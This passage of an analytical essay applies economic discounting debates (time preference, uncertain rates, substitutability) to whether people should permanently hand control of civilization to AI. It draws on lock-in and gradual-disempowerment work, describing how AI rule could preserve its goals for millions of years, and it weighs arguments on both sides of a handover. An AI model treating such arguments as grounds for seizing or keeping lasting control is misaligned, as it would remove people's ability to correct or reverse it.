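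Shane Frederick found in 2003 that how people valued future lives against present ones varied widely with how he put the question (results reviewed in Lloyd 2021, *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*). When he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to match saving 100 this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. In another question, 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, which makes sense only if they discount future lives by more than 0.8% a year. Yet 64% said a death from pollution next year and one in a hundred years were equally bad, and 80% would rather save 100 lives in each of three generations than 300 in the present one.

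Lloyd thinks these answers support time preference on balance, since someone can find two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the nearer one. Frederick was more cautious, because asking people to choose between fewer lives now and more lives later may itself suggest to them that later lives should count for less, and because respondents may doubt that a programme will still be saving people in a century. The median number of lives a century from now that respondents treat as equal to one life today ranges from about 3 to 45, so these surveys are a poor basis for choosing δ. Even a precise figure would reflect only the preferences of people alive today.

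### Duties to those near us

Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers without thinking that strangers matter less in themselves. Mogensen applies this reasoning to generations. The next generation are our children, the one after that are our grandchildren, and the tie weakens at every step, so we may give each later generation somewhat less weight. Stern, who otherwise rejects time preference, described this as the only ethical argument for it that has some traction.

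Parfit had dismissed the idea in less than a page, objecting that family ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm and that they cannot justify a constant rate. Mogensen replies to the first objection that most people would find it much worse to turn a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger. But he accepts that the rate cannot be constant. Kinship adds to the concern we owe everybody, and once that extra concern has faded, a distant descendant still matters as much as a stranger alive today. At a constant rate of 1.5%, someone living in 500 years has a weight of 1/1,710. Family loyalty could justify this only if we gave one of our own as much weight as 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen finds this excessive and suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

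Kinship also depends on ancestry, which only roughly matches date of birth. A childless woman in Oslo may be no more closely related to a baby born in Lagos this year than to one born there in 2226, so kinship gives her no reason to favour the earlier baby. Mogensen answers with a case in which two mothers see three people drowning, a child of each mother and a stranger. They can save exactly two, but only by working together. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they should save both children. In the same way, the present generation as a whole may have reasons of kinship that no single member has, and everyone born later is a descendant of that generation.

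Mogensen names risks from AI as a problem that may call for this kind of joint decision. How far in the future people live is then a workable proxy for kinship, but only if humanity really does decide together. The executives of an AI company can't claim family ties on behalf of the species. Family ties also mostly permit partiality rather than require it. Parents may buy their child an expensive present instead of helping children in extreme poverty, but hardly anyone thinks they must, and Mogensen believes morality requires much weaker partiality than it allows. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change*, calls social discount rates "unhelpful and misleading" even for climate policy.

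Lloyd goes further and argues that nearness in time strengthens duties by itself. In one example, someone locked in a bunker can disarm only one of two missiles. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the second will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked would disarm the first. A δ of only about 0.26% a year is enough to justify that choice, so the example gives little support to the rates economists use. Lloyd argues that people close together in time can influence many of the same events, and that this shared responsibility binds them somewhat as friendship does.

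Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, doubt that people acquire special duties just because they could influence the same events. They think it matters more that people can help those who come after them but not those who came before. In their example, an accident has trapped miners in two shafts, and rescuers can pass through a tunnel from shaft A to shaft B but not back. Rescuers from either shaft can reach the miners in B, but only rescuers already in A can reach the miners in A. A rescuer in A should therefore help the miners there first. Similarly, people alive now can get help only from one another, while later people can get help from us as well as from one another.

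A permanent handover reverses this reasoning, because nobody born afterwards could restore human control. On this matter, later people would depend entirely on those alive before the handover. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that time preference probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

Lloyd agrees with Mogensen that there must be a minimum weight for later people, because no distance in time could justify saving one person today instead of a billion later. But Lloyd finds it plausible that this minimum is below 1/500 of the weight of people today. At 1/500, a thousand years of lost control in the far future would count for as much as two years of it today, and a million years would count for as much as 2,000. A discount based on duties to those near us can therefore leave a distant loss small or enormous, depending on how long it lasts.

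### Comparisons that come out the same at any rate

For some choices δ makes no difference. Ord noticed that it cancelled out of an economic model of AI and extinction risk, and worked out how far the result generalizes. Let V be the total value of the future, which is each year's welfare per person times the number of people alive, times whatever weight we give to that year. A technology that multiplies welfare in every year by k raises the total to kV. If it also brings an immediate risk of extinction, and humanity survives with probability p, its expected value is pkV. It is worth having if

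pkV > V, or pk > 1.

V cancels out, so the largest acceptable risk doesn't depend on δ or the size of the population. If a technology doubled the quality of life forever, the most anyone should accept for it would be a 50% risk of extinction, whether they used Stern's δ or Nordhaus's. The weights don't have to fall at a constant rate, so the result also holds for someone who discounts for kinship.

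A reader of Ord's essay objected that most existential risk comes from the wrong people or AI systems gaining control, rather than from extinction. The same method can handle this. Suppose a handover has probability p of success, and multiplies the welfare of every later year by k if it succeeds and by a fraction b if it goes badly. It is then worthwhile if pk + (1 − p)b > 1. With made-up values of 1.5 for k and 0.1 for b, the left side is 1.22 if the chance of success is 80%, so the handover is worthwhile, and 0.94 if the chance is 60%, so it is a mistake. Both results hold at any δ.

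This works only if the handover changes every year's welfare in the same proportion. If people in control would reach the same prosperity thirty years later, a temporary gain must be weighed against a permanent loss, and δ matters again. Ord makes the same point about choices between delay and risk. Suppose a handover today has a 60% chance of bringing a permanent yearly gain and otherwise changes nothing, and that thirty years of research would improve those odds. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of success rises above 61.8% when δ is 0.1%, but the chance has to rise to nearly 94% when δ is 1.5%.

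### A low rate raises the stakes in both directions

A high δ would make the loss of control negligible if the loss began in five centuries, but superintelligence may arrive within years. Suppose people lose control twenty years from now and are worse off by L a year forever. At Nordhaus's 1.5%, the present value of the whole loss is about 50 times L. Roughly three-fifths of that total falls within the lifetime of a child born this year who lives to eighty. This child's sixty years without control would count even on the view, described by Beard and Kaczmarek, that only people already alive matter.

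A δ near zero, on the other hand, is not enough to justify refusing a handover. In the climate dispute, a lower δ favoured early action because the costs of acting come first and almost everyone agrees that later warming does harm. With a handover, people disagree about whether the distant effects are good or bad. With δ near zero, someone who expects an AI to prevent wars and avoid ruinous mistakes for thousands of years, better than any human government could, has to count those benefits at nearly full weight.

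Suppose a handover would bring the same net benefit every year forever, after subtracting the value of lost control, but would first cause an upheaval as bad as losing 100 years of that benefit. At a δ of 1.5%, the whole stream of benefits is equivalent to about 67 years of benefit today, so the upheaval outweighs it. At 0.1%, the stream is equivalent to 1,000 years, which far outweighs the upheaval. If the net yearly effect were negative, the lower δ would likewise make the total yearly harm about 15 times as large. People who count future generations equally can therefore disagree about a handover, depending on how well they think an AI would govern.

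### When later generations cannot revisit the choice

Most decisions about the future can be revisited. Today's voters may give a loss in 2126 less than a quarter of the weight they would give the same loss now, but people in 2126 will count it in full, and the early gains will already be in the past. If they could still dismiss the AI, they would do so once they valued control more than what the AI was adding. A permanent handover binds them to a choice that an earlier generation made at its own discount rate.

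The conflict gets worse if the discount rate falls with distance, as both the kinship argument and the answers Cropper and her colleagues collected imply. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that people who discount this way will make plans and later want to abandon them, even if they learn nothing new. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak applied the idea to generations in 1968, treating saving as a game in which each generation favours itself and the next one decides again.

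Suppose each generation gives every later generation half the weight it gives itself. A handover would bring a gain of 9 to the generation that makes it and a total loss of 15 to all later generations. When people today consider whether their great-grandchildren should accept, they halve both numbers, and the loss of 7.5 outweighs the gain of 4.5. But when the great-grandchildren decide, they halve only the loss, because the gain is their own. The gain of 9 then outweighs the loss of 7.5, so they accept. Every generation, including today's, would therefore accept a handover that it would want later generations to refuse.

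With saving, the damage is limited because a generation that inherits too little can save more. Arrow uses the same game to explain why societies behave as if δ were positive, but he assumes that investments are reversible. If a handover of control to AI is irreversible, the first generation to accept one decides for all later generations.

One defence of time preference is also weaker when the decision is whether to hand control to AI permanently. Broome called it incoherent for a society to value the same lives differently at different dates. Mogensen replies that a society consists of different people over time, who have different loyalties, so we shouldn't expect their priorities to match. That is a good reason to let each generation act on its own priorities, but a permanent handover would stop later generations from doing so.

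Lloyd imagines a man who sets up a foundation to support his wife's archaeological work, knowing that he will be widowed and then marry a cancer researcher. He has a reason now to write a charter he can never change, although he will later have good reason to spend the money on cancer research. Lloyd grants that the man also has reasons to leave himself some freedom. A generation that hands power to an AI could likewise want it to hold later people to present priorities, but it would be binding other people rather than its own later self.

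The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed a way of ranking futures that gives the present less power. *An Axiomatic Approach to Sustainable Development* (1996) calls a ranking a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it places one future above another, there is some date after which no change to either future could reverse their order. Discounting at any constant positive δ has this property as long as yearly welfare stays within fixed limits. Chichilnisky also rejects the opposite extreme, in which only the long run counts. Her criterion adds a discounted sum of welfare to a separate term for the level at which welfare settles in the long run. Curing diseases thirty years sooner would leave the second term unchanged. A permanent loss of control would lower it, even if the loss began a thousand years from now, and it would rise if an AI governed better forever.

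## Uncertain discount rates and how long the loss would last

Every calculation so far has used one discount rate at a time, but nobody knows what capital will earn in 2300, and economists still disagree about δ. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman 1998) explains why, over long periods, we should average the present values that the plausible rates produce instead of discounting at the average rate. The effective discount rate then approaches the lowest plausible rate as we look further into the future.

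### Averaging present values

Suppose the right consumption discount rate is either 1% forever or 5% forever, with equal odds. A payment of £1,000 in a hundred years is worth £368 today at 1% and about £7 at 5%, so on average it is worth £187. Discounting at 3%, the average of the two rates, would give only £50. The single rate that gives £187 is 1.7%, which economists call the certainty-equivalent rate. For a payment t years away it is

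R(t) = −(1/t) × ln(½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.05t)).

Here e^(−rt) is the present value of £1 received in t years if interest compounds continuously at rate r. It is close to 1/(1 + r)^t when r is small.

| Years from now | £1,000 at 1% | £1,000 at 5% | Average value | Certainty-equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £905 | £607 | £756 | 2.8% |
| 100 | £368 | £7 | £187 | 1.7% |
| 400 | £18 | less than a penny | £9 | 1.2% |

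After 400 years the 5% case contributes almost nothing, so the average is half the value at 1%. That halving makes little difference to the yearly rate when spread over four centuries. The rate for waiting one more year falls even faster and is already down to 1.07% by year 100.

A permanent loss of L a year has a present value of 100 times L at a 1% discount rate and 20 times L at 5%, which averages to 60 times L. Discounting at 3%, the average of the two rates, would give only 33 times L. Uncertainty about the rate therefore nearly doubles the weight of a permanent loss in this example. The British Treasury uses lower rates for distant years for the same reason.

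The result depends on uncertainty that lasts. If interest rates fluctuate but always revert to a known average, the long-run discount rate never falls all the way to the lowest possible rate. Weitzman thought that if rates reverted very slowly, the result would still hold for centuries, though not for millennia. The result also doesn't reduce discounting over years in which we are sure of the rate. If everyone knew that the rate would be 5% until 2076, discounting over those years alone would cut the present value of any later payment by more than nine-tenths, whatever happened to rates afterward.

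Weitzman also assumed a small investment whose payoff is unrelated to how the world turns out. A handover to AI meets neither condition, so we still have to compare welfare path by path. But part of his result still applies. Low rates go with slow growth, so a fixed loss of money matters most in futures where the promised AI boom never arrives and people have given up control for little wealth.

### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

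The economist Christian Gollier found an equally plausible calculation that gives the opposite result. Take a project that costs £100 now and pays £1,000 in a century. Weitzman would accept it, because he would value the payment at £187 today. Gollier instead calculated what the £100 would become if invested at the market rate. It would grow to £272 at 1% and £14,841 at 5%, an average of £7,557, so a project that pays £1,000 looks like a poor investment. The certainty-equivalent rate under this method rises with time, from 3.2% at ten years to 4.3% at a hundred and 4.8% at four hundred, and eventually approaches the highest plausible rate.

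Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). Both calculations add up pounds from different possible worlds as if a pound did equal good in each. But if capital earns 5% rather than 1% for a century, people who save sensibly end up much richer. With η at 1, they are about 55 times richer, so an extra pound does them only 1/55 as much good.

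If we weight the two outcomes accordingly, the 1% world gets about 98% of the weight and the 5% world about 2%. The project then has to pay at least £534 to be worthwhile, and it pays £1,000. A return of £534 on £100 over a century is 1.7% a year, the same rate Weitzman's method gave. At other values of η, the odds in Weitzman's calculation also need adjusting, because learning the rate changes how much people consume today. After that adjustment, the two methods still agree, and the discount rate still falls towards the lowest possible rate.

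### Averaging over views about δ

We could in principle learn from more data what capital will earn, but not what δ should be. In *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, Heal and Millner (2014) compare the choice of δ to disputes over abortion and the death penalty, where reasonable people hold different positions. They propose giving every position some weight. In their model, each member of a group has a constant δ, and a planner divides consumption among the members efficiently, so impatient members get more early and patient members get more later. The group's δ is then a weighted average of the members' δs, with the weight on patient members growing over time.

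If half the group uses Stern's δ of 0.1%, half uses Nordhaus's 1.5%, and η is 1, the group's δ is 0.8% today. It falls to 0.38% after a century and 0.18% after two, and eventually to 0.1%. If η is 2, the decline takes twice as long. When Heal and Millner put this declining δ into a climate model, the estimated cost of a ton of carbon dioxide was between the costs implied by Stern's and Nordhaus's values.

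Dividing consumption this way makes sense for goods that people can share out. Human control over civilization isn't one of them, because a planner can't give the impatient members control in this century and the patient ones control in the next. A simpler method, which *Choosing the Future* (Millner and Heal 2021) also discusses, is to calculate the total loss on each view and average the totals. A constant yearly loss of welfare adds up to 1,000 times its yearly size with Stern's δ and 67 times with Nordhaus's, so the average with equal weights is 533 times.

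Equal weights aren't obviously fair, because the view with the lower δ produces much larger totals and dominates the average. In one calculation, Millner and Heal therefore weight each view in proportion to its δ, so that all views contribute equally when welfare is constant. The present value of a permanent loss is then only 125 times its yearly size, less than a quarter of its value under equal weights, even though the group's δ declines to 0.1% in both cases.

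A group could also vote. In a model that Millner and Heal describe, each generation votes on how much to consume while anticipating later votes, and the outcome is the one its median member prefers. With the survey median of 0.5% for δ, a permanent loss would be worth 200 times its yearly size. Feng and Ke, however, count the views of later generations as well as those of living people, and require the combined ranking to discount at a constant rate. If people's ideas of welfare differ enough, the combined δ must then be lower than even the most patient person's.

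Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, replaces the planner who averages everyone's views with people who each keep their own δ but accept that they may change their mind, and who care about the future partly as their later selves would judge it. In the simplest version, from Millner's *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, there are two camps. If one starts with Stern's δ and the other with Nordhaus's, and each person has a 2.5% chance a year of switching camps, people change their mind about once in forty years. Stern's camp then values a permanent loss at about 158 times its yearly size instead of 1,000, and Nordhaus's camp at about 124 instead of 67. Both camps discount the very distant future at about 0.7%. Jaakkola and Millner (2022), in *Nondogmatic Climate Policy*, found that allowing for one change of view every forty years cut the range of estimated carbon costs fivefold.

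The shared long-run rate in this model is a mixture of the two views' rates, and it approaches the lower one only if people hardly ever change their minds. The model also assumes that we should defer to our later selves even if we now think they would be wrong. Someone who thinks discounting later people's welfare is plainly unjust may accept that they could one day support it, but see no reason to give that possible future opinion any weight today.

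An average that gives any weight to a δ of exactly zero is infinite. Weitzman pointed out in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* that even a tiny probability of values close to zero can make expected losses grow without limit. In practice, the chance of extinction keeps the total finite.

### Extinction risk as a reason to discount

If humanity has a yearly chance h of going extinct, the chance that anyone is alive in t years is about e^(−ht). Multiplying future welfare by that chance is the same as discounting it at the rate h. Stern's rate of 0.1% a year implies a roughly 10% chance of extinction over a century. Millner and Heal call both the figure and the assumption that it stays constant somewhat arbitrary.

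In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) defends this practice and sets out when it is legitimate. The risk of an event may be included in the discount rate only if our decision doesn't affect the event's probability and everything after the event would be equally good or bad whatever we decided. For climate policy, human extinction from an unrelated cause meets both conditions, because emission cuts can't benefit people after humanity is extinct. A plague unrelated to the climate fails the second condition, because earlier policies would affect the size of the population and therefore how many people the plague kills.

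Besides extinction, Mintz-Woo counts a 1% chance that people will have left Earth by 2100, and another 1% chance that they will live on Earth but be shielded from the climate by then, for instance under domes. Including these brings the rate to 0.12%. Mintz-Woo also thought that AI was too unlikely to transform human life this century to affect the figure. That judgement now looks wrong, although the paper allowed that fast technological change could make these other possibilities matter more than extinction.

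Parfit objected that such a discount rate misdescribes our moral view, because it treats distant harms as less important when they are only less likely. Broome would rather list every outcome with its probability. Mintz-Woo replies that with a discount rate, we don't have to decide how bad extinction is. As long as extinction would be equally bad on both paths, how bad it is doesn't affect the comparison.

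Few extinction risks pass Mintz-Woo's tests when the decision is whether to hand control to AI. Supporters expect an AI in charge to prevent pandemics, nuclear wars and perhaps asteroid impacts, while opponents fear that it would be the greatest danger. We have to count these risks explicitly, on the path where they arise, rather than in the discount rate. Only risks that would be the same on either path belong in h.

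Suppose the yearly extinction risk is 0.2% if people stay in charge and 0.1% under AI rule, and that δ is 0.1%. Let a year of life be worth 1 without human control and 1 + v with it. Ignoring for now the chance that people lose control some other way, the future is worth 1/0.002 = 500 after a handover and (1 + v)/0.003 without one. Keeping control is better only if v is more than 0.5, that is, if control makes each year of life more than 50% better. If we had put a 0.2% extinction risk into the discount rate for both paths, keeping control would have looked better at any positive v, because we would have left out the main benefit of the handover, its lower extinction risk. Using a separate risk for each path counts against a handover if AI rule is the more dangerous path.

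### What keeping control is worth

Let λ be the yearly chance that people lose control without a handover. The cost of a handover in year t is then v multiplied by three things: the weight of that year's welfare, the chance that humanity still exists, and the chance that people would still have been in control. These are e^(−δt), e^(−ht) and e^(−λt). Adding up over all years gives

v ∫₀^∞ e^(−(δ + h + λ)t) dt = v/(δ + h + λ).

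If δ is 0.1% and h + λ is 0.2%, keeping control is worth about 333 years of v. If h + λ is 2%, it is worth about 48 years of v. The table also gives the results for δ at zero and at Nordhaus's value.

| | h + λ = 0.2% | h + λ = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 500 | 50 |
| δ = 0.1% | 333 | 48 |
| δ = 1.5% | 59 | 29 |

When h + λ is 2%, people who count all generations equally and people who follow Nordhaus differ by less than a factor of two in how much they value the loss, because most of the argument about δ concerns centuries in which, at that hazard, people would probably have lost control anyway. When h + λ is 0.2%, they differ by more than a factor of eight.

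If human control has a 2% chance of ending each year, there is an even chance that it will end within 35 years. At 0.2% a year, reaching an even chance takes nearly 350 years.

Losing control by accident belongs in the discount rate only if the world afterwards is as good as the world after a handover. Many supporters think it would be much worse. They want people to hand power deliberately to an AI with good aims because they expect the alternative to be a gradual loss of power to whatever systems win the competition. If that outcome is worse than a handover by d a year, we have to subtract the expected damage:

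v/(δ + h + λ) − [λ/(δ + h + λ)] × d/(δ + h).

The term in square brackets is the discounted chance that people lose control by accident, and d/(δ + h) is the harm from then on. If δ, h and λ are all 0.1%, keeping control is worthwhile unless d is more than twice v. If λ is instead 1.9%, that threshold falls to about a tenth of v. A high λ strengthens the case for a handover because it shortens the time people would have kept control and makes a worse outcome more likely. The formula assumes that people never get another chance to hand over control before they lose it, which may be too pessimistic.

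### How permanent AI rule could be

The value v/(δ + h + λ) also holds only if people never regain control after a handover. Suppose AI rule has a yearly chance μ of ending and returning power to people, who could then lose it again at the rate λ. The effect of a handover on the chance of human control then fades at the rate λ + μ, so keeping control is worth v/(δ + h + λ + μ). With δ + h + λ at 0.3%, a μ of 1% would cut that value from 333 years' worth to 77.

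Human history suggests a fairly high μ. Rulers die, their successors want different things, officials disobey, and rivals win wars. In their 2022 essay *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, could remove most of these causes of change. Software does not age. An institution run by AI could keep many copies of its goals in different places, detect errors by comparing them, and restore damaged ones. If later systems disagreed about what the original instructions meant, they could consult a stored copy of the AI that first received them. An institution that also dominated the world's economy and armed forces would have no rival on Earth able to overthrow it. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of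 years, and plausibly trillions.

That claim is about what would be technically possible, and it depends on whether people can first give an AI stable goals. Someone would also have to want lock-in. A handover could include an expiry date, or an instruction to return power if most people asked for it. It is uncertain whether such terms would hold, but the techniques that could preserve an AI's other goals could also preserve these.

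Once AI rule would last a very long time, making it last even longer hardly changes the value of keeping control. In the example above, keeping control is worth 333 years if AI rule would last forever, and almost the same if it would last a million years. If it would last a thousand years on average, the value falls to 250 years. The case against a handover therefore requires AI rule to last only for centuries, not trillions of years. Several human dynasties have lasted for centuries without any of these techniques.

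### How long people would keep control anyway

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes the strongest case for a high λ. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so people can force change by withdrawing their cooperation. If AI does this work more cheaply, people lose that leverage even if they keep the right to vote. This can happen without any AI seizing power or any single step looking dangerous.

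The losses can also reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money to spend on lobbying, and a government that depends on taxes from AI companies has more reason to listen to them than to voters. AI-written news and entertainment might make the change seem natural. Competition between countries could keep the process going even if most people dislike it.

Oil states are a rough test of this argument, since their governments can fund themselves from exports instead of their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. This suggests that losing economic leverage makes human control more fragile but doesn't guarantee its end. Norway's government still depends on people to staff its police, courts and army, though, and AI could weaken that dependence too.

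None of this gives a yearly probability, and λ may not be constant. If AI makes lock-in possible, people could also use it to protect human control, for example by having AI systems enforce a constitution that keeps elected governments in charge. The danger would then be greatest in the decades before such protections exist. Suppose h + λ is 2% for fifty years and 0.2% after that. With δ at 0.1%, control today is worth about 148 years of v, about three times as much as if the 2% lasted forever. Most of that value comes after the first fifty years, even though people have only about a 37% chance of still being in control by then.

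### Does the far future still count if the risks persist?

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, a 2023 paper, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think extinction risk is high should expect much less from the future. Suppose each century is worth the same, C, and humanity has a chance r of going extinct in every century, including this one. The expected value of the future is then

C(1 − r) + C(1 − r)² + C(1 − r)³ + … = C(1 − r)/r.

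At a risk of 20% per century, the expected value of the future is four centuries' worth. Removing all the risk from this century alone would raise the total to C/r, where C is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. The gain is one century's worth, whatever r is. A handover that protected people only from this century's dangers would therefore be worth no more than that, before subtracting the loss of control. To claim that a handover is worth much more, supporters have to argue that AI rule would keep the risk low for many centuries.

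The risk may fall after a dangerous period, as people become wiser or settle other planets, although Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting this weak. We don't have to be confident that it will fall for the possibility to matter, because Weitzman's reasoning applies to uncertain hazards as well as to uncertain interest rates. If h + λ has an even chance of being 0.2% or 2%, and δ is 0.1%, keeping control is worth 190 years of v on average. Using the average hazard of 1.1% would give only 83. The low-hazard case accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total, because human control lasts much longer in that case. If we gave it only a 1% chance, however, the average would be about 50, only slightly more than the 48 we would get by ignoring it.

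Tarsney's 2023 paper *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* addresses the related worry that later events will wipe out whatever difference we make today. People might lose control after refusing a handover, or recover it after accepting one, and either would make the original choice stop mattering. Tarsney finds that the far future can still dominate expected value calculations, partly because humanity might spread through space and grow vastly in number. But this result may depend on tiny probabilities of outcomes with enormous value, and Tarsney is unsure whether we should base our decisions on those.

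This problem hardly arises if v is constant and δ is 0.1%. Human control is then worth at most 1,000 years of v in any scenario, so a scenario with a one-in-a-million chance adds at most about nine hours of v. Very unlikely scenarios can dominate the expected value only if δ is practically zero or v grows with the population.

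## Can greater wealth make up for lost control?

Those estimates assume that v, the value that control adds to a year of life, stays the same as people get richer. If wealth can substitute for control, losing control matters less in a richer world, but if it can't, control may be one of the few things people there still lack. Climate economists have had much the same debate about whether wealth can substitute for nature.

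In *Global warming* (1999), the economist Eric Neumayer argued that critics of Nordhaus were attacking the wrong assumption. Nordhaus's model assumes that a dollar of extra consumption fully makes up for a dollar of damage to nature. If that is right, Neumayer thought, a low discount rate is hard to defend, because later people will be much richer anyway and other public investments would help them more than cutting emissions. *A missed opportunity* (Neumayer 2007) made a similar complaint about the Stern Review. Neumayer found Stern's ethical reasons for a low rate defensible but unlikely to win wide public support. He thought a better argument was that climate change destroys things that no amount of consumption can replace.

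According to Hormio's *Climate change mitigation, sustainability and non-substitutability* (2017), people in 2200 are eight times better off than people today even in Stern's worst case. Anyone who thinks wealth can replace nature will wonder why poorer people today should make sacrifices for richer people in the future. Under this view, which economists call weak sustainability, we may use up nature as long as we leave enough machines, knowledge and other capital in its place. Strong sustainability holds that some parts of nature, especially those that support life, have no replacement. People who would refuse to hand control to AI, however rich it made everyone, see control as irreplaceable in the same way.

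### Why a fixed good becomes more expensive

Most goods fall between these extremes. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one good replaces another. If a good's price rises by 1% relative to other goods, people buy σ% less of it relative to the others.

Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, let welfare depend on ordinary consumption, C, and the quality of the environment, E. In their model, the amount of consumption people would give up for a little more E is proportional to (C/E)^(1/σ). This relative price therefore rises each year by

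p = (g_C − g_E)/σ,

where g_C and g_E are the growth rates of the two goods. Domestic servants are an everyday example. Perhaps one household in twenty employed a maid a century or two ago, and the share is no higher now, although incomes have risen enormously, because maids' wages have risen about as fast.

To value a future loss of nature, we should start from today's price, raise it by p a year and then discount it at r. The net discount rate is r − p, which is negative when p is greater than r.

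Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, tested how much this matters by adding a second good to Nordhaus's climate model. They assumed that people get 10% of their welfare from the environment today and that σ is 0.5. With a high δ, which starts at 3% and falls slowly, the original approach lets carbon dioxide pass 600 parts per million by 2100. With Stern's δ of 0.1%, the best policy keeps it just under 450. When Sterner and Persson kept the high δ but let the relative price of nature rise, the best policy again kept carbon dioxide to about 450, so the price change had about as much effect as switching to Stern's δ.

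That result depends heavily on σ. The effect almost disappeared when Sterner and Persson raised σ to 1. Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues (2024) report in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* that studies of what people would pay for nature imply that its value rises by 0.4% to 0.8% for each 1% rise in income. In Hoel and Sterner's formula, this means a σ of 1.25 to 2.5, which suggests that nature is easier to replace than Sterner and Persson assumed.

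Relative prices still matter at those values. Drupp and colleagues propose that governments let the value of ecosystems rise in step with incomes, which corresponds to a σ of 1. With growth and the discount rate both at 2%, this more than doubles the present value of a century of benefits from nature, even if nature doesn't decline. Nobody can meet rising demand for national parks by making more of them, as a company can with television shows.

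### The same calculation for control

It is also hard to produce more human control over civilization. Suppose consumption per person grows by 5% a year while the amount of control stays fixed. The relative price of control then rises by 10% a year if σ is 0.5, and by 2.5% if σ is 2. If δ is 0.5% and η is 1.25, r is 6.75%. The last column of the table shows how much it is worth today to avoid losing £1,000 worth of control, at its current value, in fifty years.

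| σ | Yearly rise in the price of control | Net rate r − p | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | −3.25% | £5,100 |
| 0.8 | 6.25% | 0.5% | £780 |
| 1 | 5% | 1.75% | £420 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 4.25% | £120 |
| Perfect substitutes | 0% | 6.75% | £34 |

The net rate is exactly δ when σ equals 1/η, which is 0.8 here. Control then adds the same amount to welfare whether people are rich or poor, so v is constant. Dividing a lost sum of money by r instead assumes that money and control are perfect substitutes. The choice between δ and r therefore depends on σ, and most plausible values of σ give a rate between the two.

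The negative rate at a σ of 0.5 wouldn't last. Hoel and Sterner point out that scarcity changes r as well as p. As consumption grows, control makes up a larger share of the total value of what people have, and the net rate rises back towards δ. If control starts at 10% of the total, its share reaches half after about 45 years of 5% growth.

Control also has many parts. Few people would mind if an AI ran the bus timetable, but many would mind losing the power to dismiss a government. Sterner and Persson argue that when some parts are hard to replace, they come to dominate the value of the whole, so an average σ would be too high. But wealth can also give people more control over their own lives, for instance by freeing them from work they dislike. If control in this wider sense grew by 2% a year, its price at a σ of 0.5 would rise by 6% a year instead of 10%.

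### What happens when all of it goes

The formula for p describes small changes in how much of a good people have, but a full handover would remove all human control. Sterner and Persson use the example of food, which they say makes up about 24% of world output. Losing 1% of it might cost about 0.24% of output, but losing all of it would cost far more than 24%, because people would give everything they had for the last of the food.

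Hoel and Sterner's model has this built in. With σ at 0.5 and control starting at 10% of total value, consumption and control together are worth

1/(0.9/C + 0.1/E),

where C and E are both 1 today. As E approaches zero, 0.1/E grows without limit and the total falls to zero, however large C is. The next table shows the total after consumption has grown a hundredfold. Today's total is 1.

| Control that remains | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
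|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.2 | 63 | 83 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 59 | 82 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 50 | 82 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 40 | 81 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 81 |

At a σ of 0.5, losing nine-tenths of human control cancels a hundredfold increase in wealth. At a σ of 2, losing all human control makes the outcome about 2% less valuable. Both results follow from our choice of σ, and nobody has observed people in anything like these conditions. The column for a σ of 1 is especially hard to believe, because in it the last 1% of control is worth more than the other 99% combined.

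The collapse is realistic for food, because people die without it. But most people in history had no say in who governed them, and many of them still had lives worth living. An opponent of a handover can't use a σ below 1 to prove that control is irreplaceable, because choosing that value already assumes it. A supporter who picks a σ of 2 likewise assumes that control hardly matters. It seems safer to ask directly how much worse life would be without control, and why.

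### Control as an end or a means

Hormio borrows a distinction from the philosopher John O'Neill. A technical substitute does the same job as the original, as when saccharin replaces sugar. An economic substitute may do a different job but leaves the person equally well off.

If control matters only because it helps people get good government, an AI that governs better can substitute for it. People who lose control then need no compensation, because they have lost nothing they wanted for its own sake. Scott Alexander's God scenario makes sense on this view. Control still has value as insurance while people are unsure how well the AI will govern. Better evidence about the AI would lower that value, but greater wealth might not.

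If control matters in itself, no AI can be a technical substitute for it, because having someone choose well for you is not the same as choosing. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) objects to a future run by benevolent AI, partly by describing smaller cases. In one, a friend of Zhou's asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of the video game Pokémon Blue, a game the friend had never speedrun, and had a new world record within a couple of days. The friend got a real record but missed most of what makes setting one worthwhile. Dario Amodei's remark that people should sometimes stay in charge even if they make worse decisions also makes most sense if control is partly an end in itself.

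We can separate the two views by imagining an AI that is certain to govern well by every measure except human control. If control is only a means, that world lacks nothing that matters. Many people would still feel a loss, much as grown children with wise and generous parents still want to choose their own work and partners.

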